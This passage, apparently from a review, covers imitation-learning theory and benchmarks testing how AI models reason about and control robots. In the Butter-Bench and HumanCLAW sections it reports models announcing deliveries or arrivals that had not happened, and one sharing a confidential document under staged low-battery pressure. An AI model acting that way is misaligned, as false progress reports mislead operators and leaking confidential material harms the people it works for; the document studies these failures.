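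Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, let it act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each. They add the answers to the old data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. If a policy drifts towards the edge of the track, the next policy is therefore trained on examples of how to steer away from it.

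The expected number of extra bad steps is then roughly uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most extra bad steps that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u = 1 and ε is still 0.001, a 100-step task has 0.1 expected extra bad steps, compared with the earlier bound of 10.

This guarantee has several conditions. The demonstrator has to be available throughout training, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task. For ε to be small, a single policy has to match the demonstrator's answers well across all the collected situations. The proof also requires a learning method with a mathematical guarantee that large neural networks generally lack. Finally, mistakes have to be recoverable. A demonstrator can steer a drifting car back to the middle of the road but can't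 do much about a smashed glass, and in such cases u can be as large as T.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A policy trained only on a person's driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

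DAgger wouldn't solve the problem for the robot with the cups. The demonstrator would keep answering "hard" for wet cups and "soft" for dry ones, but the robot still couldn't tell wet cups from dry ones. It would need to learn from whether the cups fell.

### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can work much better for learning long tasks than the εT² bound suggests. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. They then count the runs that contain any mistake, rather than mistakes per step as in the older argument.

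Under their assumptions, the share of runs in which the copy departs from the demonstrator shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recordings, however long the runs are. If the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, the expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most that one run can lose. For a task where every step counts, R is T, so the loss grows in line with T and not with its square.

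This is consistent with the older bound. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong independently, nearly one run in ten contains a mistake, and the loss in performance can grow with the square of T. The newer result is that good training directly reduces the number of runs with mistakes, so the mistakes can't be scattered across a large share of runs. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, even one with DAgger's access to the demonstrator, can improve on this growth across all problems in the same setting. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying worse when rewards were scaled so that long and short runs were comparable.

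One assumption is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. The cup robot doesn't meet this assumption, because no policy that uses only the camera can do what the demonstrator does. Another assumption is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do. The demonstrator must also always do the same thing in the same situation. When the demonstrator's actions vary, as people's do, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T² in the worst case, and interactive corrections don't remove that growth in general.

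Continuous actions add a further difficulty, because the guarantee for plain copying depends on something close to an exact match. A chess program can match the demonstrator's move exactly, but if a demonstrator turns a robot's wrist by 31.4 degrees, a very good copy might turn it by 31.3. With small errors like this, the copy gets every action wrong by an exact-match standard.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks where the demonstrator moves smoothly and predictably and the physical system is stable, so any disturbance would quickly die away by itself. Even so, if the copy is also a smooth and simple function of the current situation, its error when it acts over T steps can be at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about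 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, and nothing in the recordings shows which one they came from. Each world has its own demonstrator, whose reactions keep that world stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't resemble the demonstrations. A policy that copies the demonstrations well will make at least one world unstable, and small errors then grow at every step. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing and moving at random both ended up beating every learned policy.

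The result depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. The theorem is therefore one of the better arguments that a robot gains something from acting, although a good simulator or a physics textbook might supply the same knowledge.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the policy refined random noise into an action, and even less when it also committed to several actions at a time. Many recent VLAs already do both. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. But if the system itself can be unstable, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

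The theorems don't determine which case applies to a real robot. Foster and colleagues simulated a walking robot with continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow with the length of the task, so the bad cases aren't universal. The theorems also don't give the size of ε for a particular VLA, and a bigger model with more recordings may make ε small enough.

### Relying on the wrong cue

A learner can also fail because it has too much information, rather than too little as in the cup example. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan and colleagues, gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard predicts braking very well from the light. But when the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on. A policy that couldn't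 see the dashboard would drive better, because it would have had to predict braking from what was on the road, such as a pedestrian.

This is causal confusion, a form of shortcut learning in which the system's own actions affect the cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual symptom as low error on the recordings but poor performance once the policy is in control. A test on held-out recordings would miss the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well in those.

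The misleading cue is often the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. If a recording has ten actions a second and the driver switches between braking and not braking once a minute, repeating the previous action is right 599 times out of 600, but a car that follows this rule from a standstill never moves.

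De Haan and colleagues proposed learning a policy for every subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the policies act. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets. The researchers saw signs of the problem in natural settings but tested their solution only in simpler, artificial ones. DAgger helps here, unlike in the cup example. Once the policy drives, the recordings will include a pedestrian ahead with the light off, and the demonstrator will label those moments "brake".

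Whether a model develops causal confusion depends on the data and the training method, so a large model won't necessarily have it. More varied recordings can break the link between the cue and the action. Later experiments have looked for causal confusion in trained robot policies.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, describes a related error in sequence models, which include language models. A sequence model predicts what comes next from everything so far, including its own earlier outputs. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistakes "auto-suggestive delusions", commonly shortened to "self-delusion".

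In the cup example, a sequence model trained on the recordings initially assigns a 50% chance that the next cup is wet. Without touch data, it picks a grip at random, say soft, and that grip becomes part of the sequence. In the recordings, a soft grip always meant a dry cup, so the model now predicts as if the cup were dry and puts the chance of a drop at 5%. The real chance is 47.5%, because the model's choice of grip has no effect on whether the cup is wet.

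In symbols, the model uses P(wet | soft) = 0 where it should use P(wet | do(soft)) = ½. The demonstrator's grip was evidence about the cup because the demonstrator had felt it, but the model chooses its own grip at random, so that grip is not evidence about the cup. Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model treats its own actions as interventions, and that training can teach it to do so if the demonstrator gives feedback on the actions the model chooses.

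Self-delusion requires the demonstrator to know something that the model can't observe. If the recordings included touch, the grip would add no information about wetness, so the mistake wouldn't arise. The argument also covers only models that have learned just to predict recordings. Developers often train large models further on the results of their own outputs, which may teach them to distinguish their own actions from a demonstrator's. The mathematical results don't establish how often these models still make the mistake.

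### Learning to experiment by watching

A learner that only watches may still learn how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, supports this with a formal argument and experiments. For example, the cup recordings might show someone trying both grips on each new batch of cups and then keeping the one that drops fewer. A policy that copies this procedure can find the better grip for cups that appear in no recording, as long as it can act when it encounters them.

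Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used what it found to reach a goal. The agents then discovered and used causal links that never appeared in their training data. In a more complex environment, written explanations helped the agents learn. Explanations could help even when the training data were perfectly confounded, much as the caption "gripping hard because this one is wet" would help a learner with the cup recordings. Language models also learned strategies for experimenting from a few worked examples with explanations.

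This result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings showed deliberate interventions and their results, and the agents ran new experiments of their own before they needed the answers. It weakens the claim that a system has to learn by acting, since these agents learned by watching and needed to act only later, when they had a new problem to solve.

Lampinen and colleagues caution that learning by acting can be much more effective than learning passively, that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and that they made simplifying assumptions in their settings. They expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Experiments also have worse consequences for a robot than for a program, since half of the experiments in the cup example use a grip that drops nearly half the cups.

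### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model has to be.

The proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can't feel wetness and has to use one grip for all the cups, and the wear from a hard grip is a tenth as bad as dropping a cup. A soft grip is then best when fewer than about 10.4% of the cups are wet, and a hard grip is best when more are. An observer tells the robot that someone will dry a certain share of the cups, and raises that share until the robot switches from hard to soft. If it switches at about 79%, the 21%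 of the wet cups that stay wet must make up about 10.4% of all the cups, so the robot's decisions must reflect the fact that half of the cups were wet to begin with. With enough changes of this kind, an observer can also recover which variables influence which.

The theorem assumes the agent knows what has changed, and that its decision affects its reward without changing the variables it is reasoning about. The second assumption is a poor fit for a robot that moves things around. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents whose actions change their surroundings, and proves that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes the agent can observe the environment's full state, which a robot with a camera can rarely do.

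Neither result requires an agent to have learned what it knows through a body. If a model trained only on text and recordings made good decisions under enough different changes, the 2024 theorem would imply that it had learned the causes. But the theorem can't show that any existing model meets this condition, and a high score on familiar tasks isn't enough to meet it. Testers would have to change the situation in many ways and check whether the model's decisions change as they should.

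## Tests that ask models about the physical world without letting them act

Researchers can test some of what a model knows about the physical world without a robot, by showing it photographs or video and asking where things are, what will happen next, or which action turned one scene into another. For example, they might show a model a lemon beside a plate, give it the instruction "put the lemon on the plate", and ask which of four pictures shows the result. The model answers in words or by picking an option, so a slipping motor or a clumsy gripper can't lower its score.

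On these tests, a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know what an action does or because it misreads the picture. It may also answer correctly by using a clue in the options. The model can't choose the pictures, so if a box blocks its view, it can't look behind it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines embodied reasoning as reasoning that depends on physical interaction and real-time feedback. By that definition, a question-and-answer test covers only the part a model can do before anything moves.

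These tests bear directly on the argument about passive training, which Song and colleagues report as one explanation for language models' weakness in some basic cognitive skills. If models can't learn from passive training how actions change a scene, models trained that way should keep scoring well below people on these tests, however large they get.

### Putting pictures and actions in order

In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 8,972 questions from recordings of 29 household activities in a robot simulator, seen through the robot's own camera. Each question covers a sequence of three to ten images. In the prediction version, the model gets the first image and an ordered list of changes, such as the fridge opening and a tomato ending up inside it. It has to put the remaining images in order. In the inference version, it gets the images in order and has to put the changes in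 order.

In the prediction version with three images, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 84.6% of the individual steps right, and people got 93.6%. With ten images, GPT-5 fell to 46.9%, while people got 95.1%. GPT-5 did a little better in the inference version, scoring 55.3% with ten images, compared with 96.3% for people.

Some decline is expected because longer sequences are harder to order by chance. With three images, only two need sorting, so a random guess gets the whole order right at least half the time, while ten images leave nine to sort, which can go in 362,880 orders. But people faced the same possible orders and didn't get worse as the number of images grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to keep track of a scene as it changes.

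The models also followed the actions of right hands better than those of left hands. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, did worse when the camera's lens or viewpoint differed from a human eye's. Both results are probably because most people are right-handed and take photographs from about head height, so the training pictures include many right hands seen from above. The models seem to have learned something about having a body from pictures alone, but they learned about a human body, which differs from that of a robot with a camera on its wrist.

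Training on data about robots and physical events had a mixed effect. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1, a small VLM trained on such data, scored 56.3% in the prediction version with three images, slightly below three general-purpose models of roughly its size (58.4% to 60.8%). With ten images it scored 24.9%, while the other three scored 17.0% to 18.3%.

### From goals to motor commands

A robot has to turn a goal into movements, and a model might understand the goal without understanding the movements. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEQA*, a technical report from Northwestern University, looked for the point where understanding breaks down. They took real robot recordings and described each action at three levels:

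- The goal, such as "close the microwave".
- The motion, such as "move along positive X direction, open gripper".
- The command, a list of seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it is open.

At each level, the model either sees the scene before the action and picks the picture that shows the result, or sees the scenes before and after and picks the action. There are 8,795 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. People scored 95.6%. The best of 34 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%.

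Most of the models' mistakes at the goal level came from misreading the pictures, while most at the command level came from faulty reasoning about geometry and physics, such as which way the gripper would move.

However, the scores didn't fall steadily from goals to commands. On one of the three sets of recordings, BridgeData V2, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right goal 77.1% of the time, the right motion 44.4% and the right command 71.3%. Bao and colleagues attribute the dip for motions to rotations, since a phrase like "rotate clockwise around Z-axis" is hard to match to a change in a picture.

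The command scores look suspicious. Each command is a set of seven numbers, and Bao and colleagues made the wrong options from the right one by flipping some signs, setting the biggest number to zero, or moving numbers to the wrong positions. The right answer is therefore the option that the other three resemble, and a model could find it without looking at the pictures. On BridgeData V2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 picked the right command 74.2% of the time but the right motion only 24.8% of the time, which is chance. When it was given the command and had to pick the resulting picture, it was right 35.8% of the time. A model that understood the seven numbers should have done better. Running the same questions without the pictures would show how much of the 74.2% comes from this shortcut.

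*ActionEQA* and *ENACT* both report that models are better at working out what someone did than at predicting what an action will do. On DROID, a set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the goal from two pictures in 70.3% of cases, but picked the right result of a goal in only 52.7%. If this holds in general, models would be less reliable at planning, which requires predicting the effect of each step, than at checking whether a step had worked.

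The models may do better at inferring than predicting simply because they are better with text. In both tests, inferring means comparing several pieces of text, whereas predicting means comparing several pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest something close to this explanation. The two tests share this design feature and several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated teams. There are also exceptions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was better at predicting than at inferring on all three levels of BridgeData V2 (80.4% against 71.6% for goals).

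### Good reasons and wrong answers

In *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?*, Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues (2025) graded models' explanations as well as their answers. Their benchmark, FoMER, has 1,112 questions about videos and photographs from several kinds of robot. Some ask what the robot should do next, and others ask about risks, affordances or how to move politely among people.

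On a sample of 50 questions, human volunteers scored 84.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.0%. Each question counts for two percentage points, so the real gap could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

Across the whole benchmark, the models scored higher for their reasoning than for their answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76.3% for reasoning and 58.1% for answers. On questions about one humanoid robot, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.2% for reasoning and 34.0% for answers. A person reading the models' reasoning would probably trust them too much.

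The reasoning scores need some caution because another language model, GPT-4o, assigned them, and it may overrate fluent text. A second language model gave similar marks, but it could have the same weakness. The volunteers' marks for answers were also close to GPT-4o's, which is more reassuring, though an answer is easier to mark than an argument. One of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also had an advantage because it drafted the reference explanations that GPT-4o compared everyone's reasoning with, although people checked and edited the drafts.

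FoMER also shows how much a score can depend on how much of a video the model is given. For most of the videos, the models got eight still frames. On the video questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.0% with eight frames, 69.6% with the whole video and 51.9% with only the middle frame. The missing frames therefore accounted for around seven points of its shortfall with eight frames. Because it could earn about half the marks from a single still frame, FoMER is a weak test of whether a model understands motion.

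### Drawing a floor plan

A robot that works in a home needs to know how the rooms fit together. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could draw an apartment's floor plan from photographs of its interior. Most models produced plans no better than a random one.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since released a second version for AI agents, which can work in several steps and keep notes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an agent goes through 50 apartments with about 20 photographs each and carries a notepad from one apartment to the next. A program then compares each of the agent's floor plans with the true one, mainly by which rooms connect to which. A score of 0 is equivalent to a random plan, and 1 is perfect.

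Andon Labs reports that people score about 0.59, which is far from perfect. In May 2026, the best of 12 models was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.362, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. That is about 60% of the human score, but the comparison is rough because the human score covers only some of the apartments.

In this test, a model has to work out an apartment's floor plan from photographs and can't move through the rooms. A person in the apartment would settle most of the hard cases in a few seconds by walking down the hall and opening a door, and a robot could do the same. The model's floor plan is therefore a poor guide to how well it would find its way around if it could move and see through a camera.

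### How much the gaps say about passive training

People beat the best reported model in all four tests, but the scores for *ENACT*, *ActionEQA* and FoMER come from models of 2025 or earlier, which are old for this field. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it claims has better multimodal understanding, according to Anews' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The gaps in those three tests are probably smaller now, by an unknown amount.

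The older results are already evidence that passive training can teach this material. In the prediction version of *ENACT* with ten images, GPT-5 nano scored 16.8% and GPT-5 46.9%, while the smallest Gemini 2.5 model scored 20.3% and the largest 37.0%. The larger models presumably had no more physical experience than the smaller ones, so something else raised their scores. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5 mini scored 44.1%, nearly as high as GPT-5.

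The floor-plan results support the same conclusion. In September 2025 most models did no better than random guessing, and eight months later the best model scored more than halfway between random and human performance. The two versions of the test differ, so this isn't a clean measure of progress. But an inability inherent in passive training shouldn't shrink this quickly.

These results still support the weaker claim that passive training teaches these things slowly and unevenly. A ten-year-old has seen far fewer pictures than GPT-5 and would probably find it easy to keep track of a tomato put into a fridge. But the tests can't show that the child's advantage comes from having a body, because people differ from language models in many other ways, including having an evolved visual system. A fairer comparison, which none of these four tests makes, would take two copies of one model, let one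 of them practise in the physical world, and give both the same questions.

### Whether good answers predict good actions

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs that do better on such questions also make better robots. They turned nine openly available VLMs into VLAs in the same way and compared how well they controlled a simulated arm.

The researchers added an output module to each VLM, increasing its parameters by less than 1%, and trained the whole model by imitation learning. Each model saw one 224-by-224-pixel image at a time and had no proprioception, so it had to rely on the picture. The robots therefore differed mainly in their VLMs.

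There were three benchmarks. In Calvin, the arm attempts five tasks in a row in a scene it hasn't trained in, and the score is the average number it finishes. SimplerEnv has four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate or stacking a cube, with 24 attempts at each. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks with 50 attempts at each.

| Starting VLM | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | Libero-Long (%) |
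|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

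Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between VLMs' question-answering scores and their scores controlling robots on Calvin, but no apparent correlation on the other two benchmarks, SimplerEnv and Libero-Long. The Qwen models, which are among the best open VLMs at answering questions about images, also did best on Calvin. KosMos-2, an older and smaller model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, and the two smallest models were the top two on Libero-Long.

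This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for KosMos-2's 60.4% runs from about 50% to 70%, which includes the scores of four of the other eight models. KosMos-2 also leads only because of the cube-stacking task, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts and seven of the other eight models never succeeded. Without that task, it would rank fifth. With nine models and this much noise, a real but moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the question-answering ability of the KosMos and PaliGemma models from a different set of tasks.

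A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL models extra training on seven datasets, mostly questions and answers about skills robots need, such as pointing at a location, judging distances or telling whether a grasp succeeded. The training improved the models' answers, raising the score on one dataset built from 176,000 robot recordings by 60%. The researchers then turned the models into robot policies and tested them on Calvin, the benchmark where question-answering had seemed to matter most. None beat the model without the extra training, and most were slightly worse.

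A VLM can therefore get much better at answering questions about robots without getting better at controlling one. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use. When they kept the encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5VL-3B's SimplerEnv score fell from 48.0% to 24.0%, and PaliGemma-1 went from finishing 3.5 Calvin tasks in a row to finishing 0.5. Keeping the part that represents words fixed made little difference.

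The encoder might only have needed to adapt to simulated images. To test this, the researchers first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, then froze the encoder for the rest of the robot training. This raised the SimplerEnv score from 27.6% to 45.7%. When they also froze the encoder while the model learned to predict movements, the score barely changed, at 28.0%. Since training on real images improved performance in a simulator, simulated graphics can't have been the whole problem. An encoder trained to answer questions apparently leaves out details that a robot needs to handle objects. For example, it can encode the presence of a carrot on a table without encoding the carrot's angle precisely enough for the robot to grip it.

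That missing information came from recordings of a robot, and the model learned it without moving anything. This is another case where passive training on the right material taught a model something that passive training on captions had not. General training on images and text still helped, because policies that Zhang and colleagues trained without it performed far worse on both Calvin and SimplerEnv.

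Another reason for the weak link is that VLAs largely lose their original vision-language abilities during robot training, according to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026). A question-answering score from before that training may reflect abilities the robot no longer has.

*VLM4VLA* used no physical robots and tested VLMs only as starting points for action models. A planner doesn't go through the robot training that turns a VLM into an action model, and it uses its knowledge in the form the tests measure, by looking at a scene and writing down the next step. Scores on tests like *ENACT* may therefore be more informative about planners than about the models that move the arm.

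## Trials in which a general-purpose model directs a robot body

A model that directs a robot has to detect whether its last command worked before it issues another. Several teams have tested whether general-purpose models can do this by connecting them to robot bodies, mostly without extra training for the task.

In most of these trials, ordinary control software handles the movements, so failures usually occur because the model made a bad decision or was not given the result of its last command. Engineers can often supply the missing information by passing on more sensor readings, but it is harder to fix a model that fails to use the readings it already gets.

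### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, which also made the floor-plan test, connected six models to a real robot in an office for *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled machine built on the base of a robot vacuum, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. The model picks one command at a time, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photo or messaging someone in the office. It gets new images and an updated map when the movement ends. The robot's own software plans routes and avoids obstacles.

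Each model tried each of six tasks five times. For comparison, three people used a web page to steer the same robot with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table shows success rates in per cent for the three best models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
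| Work out which package holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in hops of at most 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Do the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. That is clearly below the human score, but the order of the top models could easily be chance. Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that training for robots didn't help Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner from the suitcase example, which scored 27%. But the difference is only four successes in 30, which could also easily be chance, and the planner failed three of the full deliveries because it kept asking clarifying questions.

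The clearest example of planning without feedback comes from the waiting task. Grok 4, from xAI, sent a message that the butter had arrived and drove to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. In the task with the empty desk, all six models failed all five attempts, although they had a camera and could have asked where the person was.

These two tasks are less clearly tests of physical understanding. The models were told that the office was very busy and that they should ask questions only when necessary, which may have discouraged them from checking. People also failed the waiting task in either a third or half of attempts (Sharrock and colleagues give both figures). That task probably tests, in part, knowledge of an unwritten rule about how to hand things over.

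Other failures had more to do with the body. While trying to read the label on a bag, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45 degrees right, decided it had gone too far, and turned 90 degrees left twice. Now facing 135 degrees away from its starting direction, it wrote that it was lost and gave up. During testing, models also drove the robot down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once the instructions mentioned that the robot had wheels, but sometimes mistook stairs for a ramp. In one case, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to take a picture and drove it off the edge.

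In an unscored episode during early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control and the battery was at 19%. The model kept receiving the same instruction to dock and the same timeout error. At first it wrote sensible reports that recommended checking the dock or moving the robot by hand. By around the twentieth repeat, it was writing pages of parody, with invented error codes, a therapy session for the robot and lyrics for a musical about docking.

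This text isn't evidence that the model felt anything, because a language model continues the text it is given. Robots often malfunction dramatically in fiction, so a transcript containing twenty identical failures is likely to be continued with a similar scene. The practical failure was that the model correctly asked for help and then received the same instruction again. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

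The team later staged a low battery and offered to repair the charger if the model shared what was on a laptop screen, which showed a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without recognising what it showed. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed the laptop's location. Finding out whether the low battery made a difference would require making the same request to a fully charged robot.

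### Sitting on air

A model can mostly treat a robot vacuum's simple body as a moving camera. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta and several universities, gave nine VLMs a simulated human-sized body. Each model had to find an object in a house, walk up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The 1,218 episodes take place in 41 simulated houses, and 597 end with sitting.

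Every half second, the model gets a picture from the body's viewpoint and a written record of recent steps. It describes what it sees, sets a goal for the next few seconds and picks a skill and a number to go with it, such as the angle of a turn or the height at which to sit. A second, shorter prompt checks whether that skill makes sense in the current situation. Separate software then turns the skill into a human movement. The body can't lose its balance in the simulator, but walls stop it and its arms and legs knock things over.

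The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1, found the target in 64.9% of episodes and reached it in 42.4%. It sat down successfully in 16.8% of the 597 sitting episodes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55.1%, 13.9% and 3.4% on the same three measures. Four of the nine models sat down in at most 0.2% of episodes.

The robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of the target to succeed. When Li and colleagues relaxed this limit to one metre, GPT-5.5's success rate rose only to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.1's to 52.5%. A bigger problem for GPT-5.5 was failing to recognise that it had arrived. Its robot came within 20 centimetres of the target in 27.7% of episodes, twice as often as it stopped there.

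In 3,706 episodes across all nine models, the model found the target but didn't reach it. In 30% of these it stopped too far away and reported that it had arrived. In another 20% it did arrive but kept going, and in 14% it kept walking into an obstacle without detecting that it was stuck.

Sitting down was harder still. The models stopped close enough to a seat in 726 episodes and failed to sit on it in 513. In 58% of those failures, the body lowered itself without the pelvis touching anything. The sit command lowers the body wherever it is standing, so the model first has to turn around and back up to the seat. This puts the seat behind the camera, so the model has to remember where it was. In another 14% of failures, the body sat on the wrong object or the floor, and in 9% it sat down properly and then moved off.

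A person backing up to a sofa feels it against their legs, but the models had no touch signal and no readings of the body's position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the failures. Their main results also don't include a comparison with a person steering the same body through the same camera, who might well miss the sofa sometimes too. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models can't keep track of a body from pictures and notes alone, but much weaker evidence about how they would do with a sense of touch.

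Missing sensors can't explain all the failures, because the second prompt prevented many mistakes without any new sensor data. In a smaller test of 100 episodes with Google's Gemma-4-31B, removing that prompt cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%, and successful sitting from 18.9% to zero. Li and colleagues had added it because, as the planner's record of past steps grew longer, the planner tended to claim progress it hadn't made. Giving the planner ten recent pictures instead of one halved the share of targets it reached. The current picture often contained enough information to prevent a mistake, but the planner didn't use it.

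### When wrong information helps

If models fail because they misread pictures, giving them a perfect description of the scene should help. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this with a mechanical puzzle called a Lockbox. Their Lockbox has two sliding bars and two rotating parts mounted on a wooden panel. Each part has two positions, and some parts block others through a hidden mechanism. The aim is to move one particular part, which requires finding out what blocks it by trial and error.

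OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move, and a real robot arm moved it. The model had up to 20 moves per attempt. It made ten attempts with colour photographs, ten with colour photographs and depth data, and ten with a written list of every part's true position.

The model solved the puzzle in eight of ten attempts with colour photographs and did equally well with the perfect list. A simple trial-and-error strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time. The model needed 15 moves to reach eight solved attempts with the list, compared with 11 with the photographs, but with so few attempts this difference could be chance. It is more surprising that the list didn't help, because the model misjudged the result of about 22% of its moves with the photographs and only 5% with the list.

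Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes themselves were useful, and tested this in a simulated Lockbox. To save money, they used an older model, GPT-4o, and gave it only written descriptions. After each move, with a fixed probability, they told the model the opposite of what had happened. With no false reports, it succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts (23.3%). With 40% false reports, its success rate was 2.85 times as high, or about 20 successes. The increase is too large to attribute to luck, even though 40% was the best of the six rates they tried. Performance fell again at higher rates.

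The proposed explanation is that false reports keep the model from repeating the same moves. When the model pulls a blocked bar, nothing moves, so the next description is the same as the last and the model is likely to make the same choices again. A false report that the bar has moved changes the description, which changes the next choice. Without false reports, the model repeated some sequence of three or more moves in about 80% of attempts. When 40% of reports were false, that figure was about a quarter lower.

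The evidence that loops cause failure is weaker than the evidence that noise helps. A failed attempt lasts the full 20 moves, which leaves more room for repetition. Someone choosing at random among four parts would repeat a three-move sequence in roughly three-quarters of 20-move attempts, but in less than a fifth of ten-move attempts. Some of the repetition may therefore be a result of failure rather than its cause. Zenkri and Brock themselves call loops a candidate mechanism.

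Either way, the experiment shows that success rates can be misleading. If an engineer fits a better camera to a robot and the success rate drops, the camera may be working perfectly and exposing a planner that gets stuck when it gets clear images. In that case, the old score depended on two faults partly cancelling each other, and it would be a bad guide to any task where a random wrong move breaks something.

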